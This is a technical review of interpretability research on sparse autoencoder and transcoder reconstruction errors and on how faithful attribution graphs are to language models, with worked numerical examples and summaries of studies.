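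Whether shrinking and vanishing spoil a circuit depends on which part of it a researcher wants to explain. In the first example, later layers receive only the activation (0.5, 0.2), which would be the same if the true feature values were 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The SAE's values are therefore adequate for explaining what later layers do, but they misrepresent what earlier layers did, because those layers wrote two strong, opposing features and the circuit shows one weak one.

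Reconstruction error can also level off before the features become stable. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, while separately trained dictionaries kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. If researchers stop training when the error levels off, they may get features, and therefore circuits, that another run would not reproduce.

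### What does a high error still show?

Deshpande shows that a small enough error limits the distortion of every readout, provided the activation vectors aren't too long. A high FVU removes this guarantee, but it doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong. Similarly, the earlier bound, ‖w‖‖ε‖, guarantees that a small enough error adds little to a later feature's input, but a large error doesn't necessarily add much.

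The rise in loss helps to show whether the model needs what the SAE leaves out. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation a short distance barely changes the predictions, but that beyond a certain point the effect grows roughly linearly with distance. An SAE with a high FVU and almost no rise in loss has probably left out little that the model needs on ordinary text. If the loss rises a lot, the features at that layer can't reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves. For a circuit, this test is most useful when it measures task performance on the task's own prompts.

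Poor SAEs can also have more features with no causal effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched learned features to known true ones and tested whether the learned features had causal effects. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of the matched features had no effect, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Some features with no effect pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the true features they matched.

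A dictionary with higher reconstruction error may give a more accurate circuit than one with lower error. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, the SAE with the true features and an L0 of 5 leaves out about six of the eleven features active on a typical input. A circuit built from it would have large error nodes, but its edges would start from real features. With the trained SAE, the error nodes would be smaller but the edges would start from mixtures of features, and neither the graph nor its completeness score would show the mixing.

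## What does the unexplained activity contain?

Errors can come from features missing from the dictionary or from mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has. Engels and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing how much of the error they could predict from the activation with a linear formula. They could predict about half. Much of the predictable half probably consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned, while the rest of the error is harder to interpret.

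### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct unusually well, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted their formulas on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

The first formula predicts the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix B:

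ε ≈ Bx

The SAE computes x̂ from x, so x determines the error completely, but the relationship need not be linear. R², the share of the error's variance that the formula predicted, ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for wider dictionaries and higher L0s. Engels and colleagues averaged R² over the error's dimensions, so an R² of 50% doesn't mean that half of every error is predictable.

The second formula predicts only the error's squared length:

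‖ε‖² ≈ a·x

This works much better, with an R² of 70–95% for most SAEs, though it is lower in the first few layers and drops steeply in the last few. Beyond the first few layers, simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active features, do significantly worse than the full activation.

A small example shows why missing features produce predictable errors. Suppose an activation (u, v) is the sum of two perpendicular features, (u, 0) and (0, v), and the dictionary has only the first. The error is always (0, v), so setting the activation's first number to zero predicts the error exactly.

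Now suppose the dictionary has both features, but the second has a threshold of 2.5. If its true value is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often, the corresponding errors are 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0. The best straight-line fit to the true value explains only about 3% of the variance in this error.

Shrinkage is also linear, because the error it leaves is a fixed fraction of x, but it isn't the main explanation. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was about 0.5, and it would be near 1 if shrinkage were the main explanation.

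### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part, Bx, linear error and the rest nonlinear error. To interpret them, they assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can represent. The error then has three components:

ε = missing features + dense part + introduced error

Introduced error is what the SAE gets wrong about the features it has learned, such as their values. Engels and colleagues expect the linear formula to predict missing features and much of the dense part, but little of the introduced error.

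The researchers checked their estimates in a simulation where they knew the answer. They took SAE reconstructions, which are sums of known features, and passed them through the SAE again as if they were activations. They deleted features from the dictionary to simulate missing features, added noise to the SAE's input to simulate the dense part, and added noise to its output to simulate introduced error. The estimates mostly tracked the noise they were meant to measure, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for introduced error.

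The method did not work as expected on artificial activations built from random directions. The interpretation therefore depends on the missing features being arranged much like the learned ones. Superposition also makes the split between linear and nonlinear error less exact. If a missing feature overlaps with many others, no linear formula can recover its value exactly, so some of that value ends up in the nonlinear error.

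### How different are the two parts?

In one test, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear errors of a Gemma 2 9B SAE, for which the two errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

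These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error were mostly unlearned features and the nonlinear error mostly mistakes, we might expect a new SAE to explain much more of the linear error than of the nonlinear error. But both SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained.

A second test measured how well a linear formula predicts squared length. Suppose two perpendicular features have values of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. The activation (x₁, x₂) can then be (3, 0), (0, 4) or (3, 4), with squared lengths of 9, 16 and 25, which the formula 3x₁ + 4x₂ gives exactly. The squared length of a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular features should therefore be predictable in the same way. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was noticeably less predictable than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer such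 features. But the formula is exact only when each feature has the same value every time it is active, so features with variable values could also make the length less predictable.

Engels and colleagues then measured how much each part matters to the model's predictions. They replaced activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with x̂ plus only one part of the error. Each part removed a share of the extra loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have removed slightly more than its size would predict. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore makes predictions worse, but this doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains features of its own. Adding back error that the SAE introduced would correct the SAE's mistakes, which should also improve predictions.

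The last test is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that nonlinear error comes from the SAE. Gradient pursuit, the stronger encoder described earlier, lowered the total error slightly but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. If nonlinear error consisted mainly of badly chosen feature values, a better encoder should have reduced it. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage. But it has to use the same directions and the same number of active features as the original encoder, so it can't fix errors caused by either.

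### Why doesn't a wider dictionary remove nonlinear error?

Engels and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. This was true of individual tokens as well as the average. For example, suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30 and a linear formula predicts 60% of its error. The nonlinear error is then 0.12 of the activation's variance. A wider dictionary might have an FVU of 0.20, of which the formula predicts only 40%, leaving the same 0.12.

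In their account, a wider dictionary reduces linear error by learning some of the missing features, while the dense part and the introduced error stay about the same. These two probably stay the same because L0 limits how many features the SAE can use on each activation, however many the dictionary contains. Raising L0 did reduce nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues also tested two other layers of each model (5 and 19 in the smaller one, 9 and 31 in the larger). In those layers, however, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider, although there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend.

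Some linear error also remained when Engels and colleagues extrapolated to much wider dictionaries at layer 20 of the larger model, which suggests that not all of it consists of features the dictionary was too small to include.

### Can earlier features explain the error?

The SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B predicted little of the SAE error there. The reconstructions of the layer 19 residual stream, the attention block's output and the MLP's output each predicted only 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of its nonlinear part.

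The layer 20 reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular because the error, x − x̂, is calculated from the reconstruction x̂.

The 6–10% figure means that tracing an error node in a circuit back to earlier features will usually explain only a small part of the error. Much of the rest probably comes from errors at earlier layers. Whatever the layer 19 dictionary misses stays in the residual stream and reaches layer 20, where a similar dictionary is likely to miss it again. A researcher who traces an error node backwards may therefore find a series of other error nodes.

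But the traceable part isn't negligible, because even a tenth of the error's variance could contribute noticeably to a later feature. The regressions also used one component at a time, so combining components might explain more of the variance.

### Rare features

The simplest possibility is that the missing features are rare ones. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount that a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. They also note that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text can lack the features for refusing requests that SAEs trained on chat data have.

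O'Neill and colleagues tested this idea by training SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance, and a linear formula predicted less of their remaining error. We would expect this if much of the linear error in general SAEs consists of specialised features that they had no room to learn. However, the medical SAEs were trained on the kind of text used in the comparison, so better-fitted thresholds and feature values could explain some of the gain.

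Unusual inputs also fit this explanation. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data take more features to describe and often have larger reconstruction errors. The disguised request for an office macro may be one such input.

Rarity can't explain everything that SAEs miss, though. Verb agreement is one of the most common patterns in English, yet the residual-stream errors matter a great deal for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes a chess experiment that also suggests this. Linear classifiers scored 0.98 at reading the state of the board from the activations of a model trained on chess games, but the best SAE scored only 0.48 when single features had to identify the same properties. Some of the missing information may have been spread over several features instead of being in the error, but the SAE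 still didn't give each property its own feature, even though these properties weren't rare.

### Traces of fine-tuning data

A model's training can leave traces that a general dictionary would not be expected to represent. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested whether SAE errors contain evidence that a particular document was used to fine-tune a model. It split activations into reconstructions and errors, then trained a separate detector on each.

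In Pythia models, using the reconstruction instead of the full activation made the fine-tuning documents harder to detect, and a detector trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. Across ten combinations of model and SAE, from six model families, detectors did better on errors than on reconstructions. Differences in the documents' length or vocabulary didn't account for this, nor did the size of the activations.

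Privacy methods that suppress SAE features could therefore leave this evidence in place. The result doesn't show that the model uses the evidence when it predicts text, because a detector can find a signal that later layers don't use.

Errors don't contain a strong signal for everything, though. The earlier experiment with professors and nurses suggested that they held little information about gender.

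### Dense and curved structure

A dense signal is one that is active on a large share of tokens. Leaving a small dense signal out of an SAE can lower the training loss. Suppose a direction has a value of 1 or −1 on every token, and each active feature adds a penalty of λ = 4 to the loss. Representing the signal would reduce squared error by 1 per token but add a penalty of 4, so the loss is lower without it. A feature with a value of 3 on one token in 10,000 does lower the loss, because each time it fires it reduces squared error by 9 and adds the same penalty of 4. Yet omitting the dense signal adds, on average, more than a thousand times as much squared error per token as omitting the rare feature would.

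Such a signal would be part of the linear error, and widening the dictionary wouldn't remove it. This could explain why Engels and colleagues expect some linear error to remain even at very large widths and suggest adding a dense channel to SAEs.

There is good evidence that activations contain dense signals. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of these features from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing an equal number of less active features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the activations and aren't just a side effect of training.

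Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A feature's value can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent both directions along a line. Some features track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. Removing one pair made the model's predictions more confident.

This is only indirect evidence about errors, because the SAEs did learn these dense signals. Sun and colleagues also explained less than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

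A feature may also be curved. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes models that arrange days and months in a circle, and shows that such a circle can be hard to interpret because several correlated one-dimensional features could also produce it. A curve can also create error. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, and the SAE has eight evenly spaced directions but can use only one at a time, most activations fall between two directions. The average FVU is therefore about 0.05, and a linear formula can predict only about 5% of this error.

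Curved structure could therefore contribute to nonlinear error. But it doesn't easily explain why this error stays constant, because sixteen directions would reduce the FVU to about 0.013.

### Features built up over several layers

A model might also compute a feature gradually, with several layers each adding part of it to the residual stream. Anthropic researchers call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE at a late layer can learn the complete feature, but SAEs at earlier layers receive only fragments, which may not correspond to anything a person would name. In a circuit, these fragments would appear as a series of error nodes leading up to the complete feature.

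In the verb-agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B, a long run of error nodes comes before the "plural subject" feature. Kutsyk and colleagues proposed cross-layer superposition as the explanation, which fits the results of their restoration experiment. They also noticed that in the early layers these error nodes connected mainly to one another and hardly at all to features.

Their experiments can't distinguish fragments from complete features that the SAEs missed, since both would help produce the features they restored. The main argument against missed features is that about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss them, even though verb agreement is common. But these SAEs were all trained in much the same way on very similar activations, so they could easily all miss the same features.

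To test their explanation, Kutsyk and colleagues tried to train a single dictionary on several layers at once. Such a dictionary should be able to represent a feature and its earlier fragments together. But too many of the dictionary's features never fired, so the experiment was inconclusive.

### Errors created by the SAE

Some of the error depends on which features the SAE uses, and this can look arbitrary. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature at a time and has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). It reconstructs the activation (2.6, 2.5) as (2.6, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 2.5). If the activation changes to (2.4, 2.5), the SAE switches to the other feature and the error becomes (2.4, 0). Moving the activation by 0.2 has moved the error by about 3.5.

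Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models. Each SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest features. Setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE kept in 74–89% of cases. The features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in feature values.

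Li also decoded these changes back into the activation and found that, on a verb-agreement task, the features that switched produced a larger change than the model had made. Since x = x̂ + ε, the error must have changed in the opposite direction to offset the excess. So when a researcher intervenes on one feature, some of the resulting change in a later error node comes from the SAE's selection rule rather than the model's computation.

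How much this matters depends on the SAE's design. Li also tested a pair of SAEs that keep every positive feature, so a feature's value rises smoothly from zero. In these SAEs, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ScopeSAE* that some of what an SAE fails to reconstruct makes the model's predictions worse. For each token, they choose the layer that matters most for predicting the next token and reconstruct the activation there. With 64 active features, the reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the lower loss to removing components that don't affect the prediction.

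This is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs, because Zeng and colleagues use the correct next token to choose the layer, so the choice could contain information about the answer. Ordinary SAEs don't use the correct token, and leaving out their errors usually makes predictions worse.

### Which part of the error does a circuit need?

Engels and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, where both parts of the error mattered roughly in proportion to their size. A particular task could depend on a much smaller part of the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two components. One contained only 6–7% of the variance but was closely tied to the words the model might produce. Replacing this component with its counterpart from a different concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of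 trials, while replacing the much larger remainder did so in only 5%. The experiment didn't involve SAE errors, and nobody seems to have replicated it, but it shows that a component with little of the variance can affect a model's answers much more than the rest of the representation does.

A more direct test would remove the linear and nonlinear errors separately from the verb-agreement circuit and measure faithfulness each time. If the circuit failed without the linear part, it would probably depend on features missing from the dictionary, or on a dense signal. If it failed only without the nonlinear part, that might be because later layers work badly on the SAE's distorted activations, even if the errors contain nothing specific to verbs.

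But nonlinear error can also contain information about the task. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for plural subjects whose value on some prompt is 2, just below its threshold of 2.5. The whole signal then goes into the error, and most of it would count as nonlinear. Copying that error into a prompt with a singular subject could still change the verb the model predicts.

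## Does adding the errors back make the explanation right?

A local replacement model matches the original model on its own prompt by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two work alike. To test whether they do, researchers make the same change inside both models and compare the responses. The more similar the responses, the greater the replacement's mechanistic faithfulness. In the main test, the responses were fairly similar one layer after the change but much less similar many layers later. Attribution graphs also leave out how the model determines which tokens to attend to, and their scores don't reflect this omission.

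### A match at one point

Take a component that computes x² and a transcoder that approximates it as 2x. At x = 3, the component outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error is 3. The local replacement model for this input is 2x + 3.

| x | Original, x² | Local replacement, 2x + 3 | Tangent at 3, 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 | 15 |

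At x = 4, the transcoder's true error is 16 − 8 = 8, but the local model still adds 3. It keeps the error constant even though the true error changes with the input. Hanna and Ameisen note that a local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the input it was built for.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, such as a tangent line. This makes the model sound slightly better than it is, because a tangent has the same slope as the curve at the point where they touch and so stays accurate for small changes. Adding a constant corrects the output at x = 3 but leaves the slope at 2 instead of 6.

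For a whole MLP, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, which records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they replace in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern of slopes. Nearly all the agreement came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

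### The right output by another route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can reproduce an output and still get the slopes wrong. In its example, the original model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number, one for positive and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons.

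Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. The original model has no special mechanism for p and handles its three 1s separately. But the transcoder learned a single "datapoint feature" that activates on p and outputs all of it, even when p made up only 5% of the data. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it uses one active feature for p, while the faithful solution uses three.

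A simple version of the datapoint feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result (if positive) to all three outputs. On p, the sum is 3, so it outputs (1, 1, 1), which is right. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original model outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the datapoint feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs.

There is no error to add back on p, so an attribution graph for p would have perfect completeness and replacement scores. But it would show each input contributing to all three outputs, while the original model connects each input only to its own output.

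Models probably memorise some of their training data, and in those cases a datapoint feature is the correct explanation. But the same feature can appear when only the transcoder has memorised the datapoint. Olah argues that SAEs have this problem less because they don't model computation, and different computations can give the same results on the training data.

As a remedy, Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which penalizes differences between the two Jacobians during training. In the toy model, it removed the datapoint feature, but some of the other features ended up slightly off. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in language models. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, the MLP's Jacobian will contain small slopes unrelated to the active feature. A similarity of 0.3 therefore does not mean 30% right, but it is low enough to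 be a concern.

An ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the real model, because it replaces a single MLP and has to match the model's state right after that step. A CLT has more freedom, since its features can write directly to much later layers. In the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example, the graph built from per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another, but the CLT graph didn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful here. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logic model whose true circuit is known, where the CLT replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers.

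### How similarly do the two models respond?

Ameisen and colleagues ran two kinds of perturbation test on real language models. The first measured how well a graph predicts which features matter to which others. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn from the original model and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Influence also predicted how much removing a feature changed the model's output better than the feature's direct edge to the output or its activity did.

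A Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If a graph predicts effects of 1, 2 and 3 and the measured effects are 1, 10 and 100, the correlation is a perfect 1. The test also didn't account for whether a feature raised or lowered the later feature. So a correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that graphs can pick out the important connections, but it is little evidence of whether they get the effect sizes right.

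In the second test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. They changed the activity of an earlier feature, or added a feature's encoder direction or a random direction to the residual stream. They held attention patterns fixed in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. In a breakdown by layer and type of change, the similarity was around 0.6 to 0.8.

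These two averages are consistent, since two changes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. So one layer after the perturbation, the local model's response is typically roughly the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the original model's.

The similarity of 0.8 and the Jacobian similarity of 0.3 come from tests that used different models and measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A change to the residual stream reaches the next layer both through the MLP and directly. The direct part is the same in the original and replacement models, so if the 0.8 includes it, the responses would look more alike than the MLP and its replacement are.

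The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. A transformer rescales activations before passing them to each layer, so if a perturbation doubles an activation's length, the original model divides by a number twice as large. The local replacement model still divides by the old number, so the next layer receives an input twice as large as it should be.

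### Why didn't larger dictionaries help?

Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error, but their responses to perturbations were slightly less faithful in direction and further off in size. This is possible because a close approximation can still have the wrong slope. For example, a staircase with ten steps approximates the line y = x between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, and one with a thousand steps does so to within 0.0005. But every step is flat, so the slope is wrong almost everywhere no matter how many steps there are.

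Real transcoders aren't flat, but larger ones seem to divide computations into narrower cases. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues give the example of features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such a feature gives the right final digit in that case but doesn't represent any general structure the model may use for addition. They also found that the larger a transcoder for 18L was, the less well its Jacobian matched the MLP's.

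Part of the mismatch comes from sparsity. If 50 features are active, a small change to the input affects the transcoder's output only through those features' 50 encoder directions. The original MLP can respond to changes in every dimension of the activation, and there are many more than 50. Sparsity explains why transcoders match poorly in general, but not why larger transcoders match worse with the same number of active features.

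The extra features may also be somewhat arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. About 9,800 features had a close match in the other transcoder when each had 32,000 features, but only about 22,000 did when each had a million. A circuit that uses the unmatched features could look quite different if someone trained the transcoder again.

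### Effects that are nearly guaranteed

Some perturbation tests are much easier to pass than others. In the earlier example of an edge, a feature with an activity of 2 added 1.2 to a later feature's pre-activation. If a researcher sets the first feature to zero in the original model while holding attention patterns fixed, that pre-activation has to fall by about 1.2, because the intervention removes exactly what the edge measures. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are nearly certain to confirm direct edges.

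Suppressing a feature tests a graph mainly through the feature's indirect effects. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the word "dog". Suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, but whether C and "dog" then fall as well depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change in B. The test that gave a correlation of 0.72 covered both direct and indirect effects, so the near-automatic direct effects probably raised the correlation.

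Interventions on CLT features are further complicated because each feature writes to many layers. Adding a feature's output at every layer during a normal run could count its effect twice, once directly and once through the MLPs it has already influenced. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a range of layers. If they change a layer 1 feature and hold the outputs fixed up to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 may respond, but the fixed values overwrite at least part of its effect on layers 4 and 5. The result depends on where the range ends. For the case studies, they usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

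### Pushing features past zero

If a feature is responsible for an output, setting it to zero should change that output. Ameisen and colleagues found that zeroing a feature often wasn't enough, and they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they switched on a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often used values well above its normal range.

In the earlier "DAG" acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of each group of features. Reversing the sign of the feature for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output, and they had to multiply its value by −5 to get a clear effect. This is partly because the group contains a single feature, whereas the group for saying "D" contains six.

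Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions only partly capture the model's mechanisms, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph. Error terms could be one reason. Suppose a later feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives 3 from an "Analytics" feature and 2 from an error that contains the same information. Setting the "Analytics" feature to zero leaves an input of 2, so the later feature still fires. Reversing the sign of the "Analytics" feature gives −3 + 2 = −1, which turns the later feature off.

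The larger intervention changes the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model did on the original prompt. A feature's value is never negative when the model runs normally, so multiplying it by −5 puts the model in a state it might never otherwise reach. The result shows that the feature's direction can affect the output, but not that the feature's normal activity produced the original output.

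### What fixed attention patterns hide

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name. But the graph is computed with the attention pattern held fixed, so it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word. The likely reason is that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time.

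The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the options are 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to the tokens of option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the part we want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

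The scores can't reveal the problem. An edge that runs through a fixed attention pattern is exact and involves no error node, so a direct path from "Sally" to the output counts as fully explained in the replacement score, and a graph consisting only of that path would score 1.

### Tracing attention to features

An attention head first calculates a score for each pair of positions, one that receives information (the query) and one that supplies it (the key). Before any normalisation of the scores, this is

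score = qᵀWk

where q and k are the activations at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix for the head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace q and k with their SAE features and errors and multiply out the result. The score becomes a sum of contributions from pairs, such as one query feature with one key feature. They also measure how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

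On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this filled in most of the missing explanation. The heads that copied "Sally" responded to two kinds of key feature, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier put the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" by pairing a "first name" feature there with a "title before a name" feature on "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed these features from the keys of the relevant heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

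On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model computed these features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

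They also found a mechanism that a graph with fixed attention would have made very hard to see. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from broadly similar features on "banana", but different attention heads carried that input. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set attended to it when the colour didn't match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries moved attention from the first set to the second and changed "Yes" to "No".

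Errors matter more in an attention score than in an ordinary edge because they can enter through both the query and the key. If features supply 0.9 of the query's contribution and 0.9 of the key's, pairs of features explain only 0.81 of the score. The attention a position gets also depends on the scores of the other positions. If "Sally" scores 3 and the only other position scores 1, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention, but it gets only 50% if the other position also scores 3. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position but have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

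Another approach is to replace attention with sparse, interpretable parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced one such replacement, Lorsa, and combined it with transcoders to recover the circuit for repeating earlier sequences in a two-layer model. That model was too limited to show more interesting behaviour. According to the release notes for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the same combination became the basis of "complete replacement models" in February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build circuit graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B and see which pairs of features cause each Lorsa unit to attend to a position.

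Replacing attention introduces new reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues tried two related methods and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They used SAEs on the residual stream instead, and so gave up the exact linear edges through MLPs that transcoders provide. Fixing the attention patterns avoids these extra errors only by leaving the attention unexplained.

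Researchers can also simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to remove most attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attention's contribution to an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The explanation applies to the retrained model, where attention may have different causes than in the original. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and look for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align, without first training a dictionary.

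### What interventions have confirmed

The best defence of attribution graphs is that their broad predictions usually held when Ameisen and colleagues tested them in the original model. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one route to "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" and another from "sport". Suppressing the features on either route greatly reduced the prediction of "basketball" but had much less effect on the features on the other route, as we would expect if the routes are parallel.

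In their addition example, the graph for 36 + 59 shows one route computing the final digit and others estimating the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 in 59 should produce 92, from 6 + 6. The model answered 91, so the graph correctly separated the final digit from the size estimate but didn't predict the exact result.

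The effects in these tests come from the original model, so the tests aren't circular. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which the original model names Sacramento as the capital after a Texas feature from the transcoder is replaced with a California one. If the transcoder badly misrepresented the computation, many of its predictions should fail.

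But the confirmed predictions are much less detailed than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and checked whether other groups rose or fell. Such a prediction can be right even if the local replacement model gets the size of the effect badly wrong. They also focused on prompts where attention wasn't the most interesting part of the computation, so their success rate may not apply to prompts like the multiple-choice question.

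An intervention can also have the expected effect without the expected mechanism. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models and open CLTs to try to reproduce an Anthropic experiment on rhyming poetry. In the original, features for a planned rhyme word were active at the line break, before the model wrote the line. The replication produced an intervention curve of the same shape, but none of its probes found the planned-word features at the line break. The models it tested had at most about 2.6 billion parameters, so the full mechanism may appear only in larger ones.

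## Which kinds of learned features leave less unexplained?

No single kind of dictionary fixes every cause of error. Adding features can fill gaps in the dictionary, while transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) change where errors enter a circuit and how many steps they affect. A dense side channel captures activity that sparse features represent poorly, and training the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions changes which activity it leaves out. Nobody seems to have compared all of these approaches on the same model and task, so they are hard to rank.

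### How much do larger dictionaries help?

A larger dictionary can add missing features and reduce the error, but even the best results Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 left a lot unexplained. Their 10-million-feature CLT for 18L had about 88 features active per token and the error of about 11.5% mentioned earlier. Their 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Haiku is the more capable model, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

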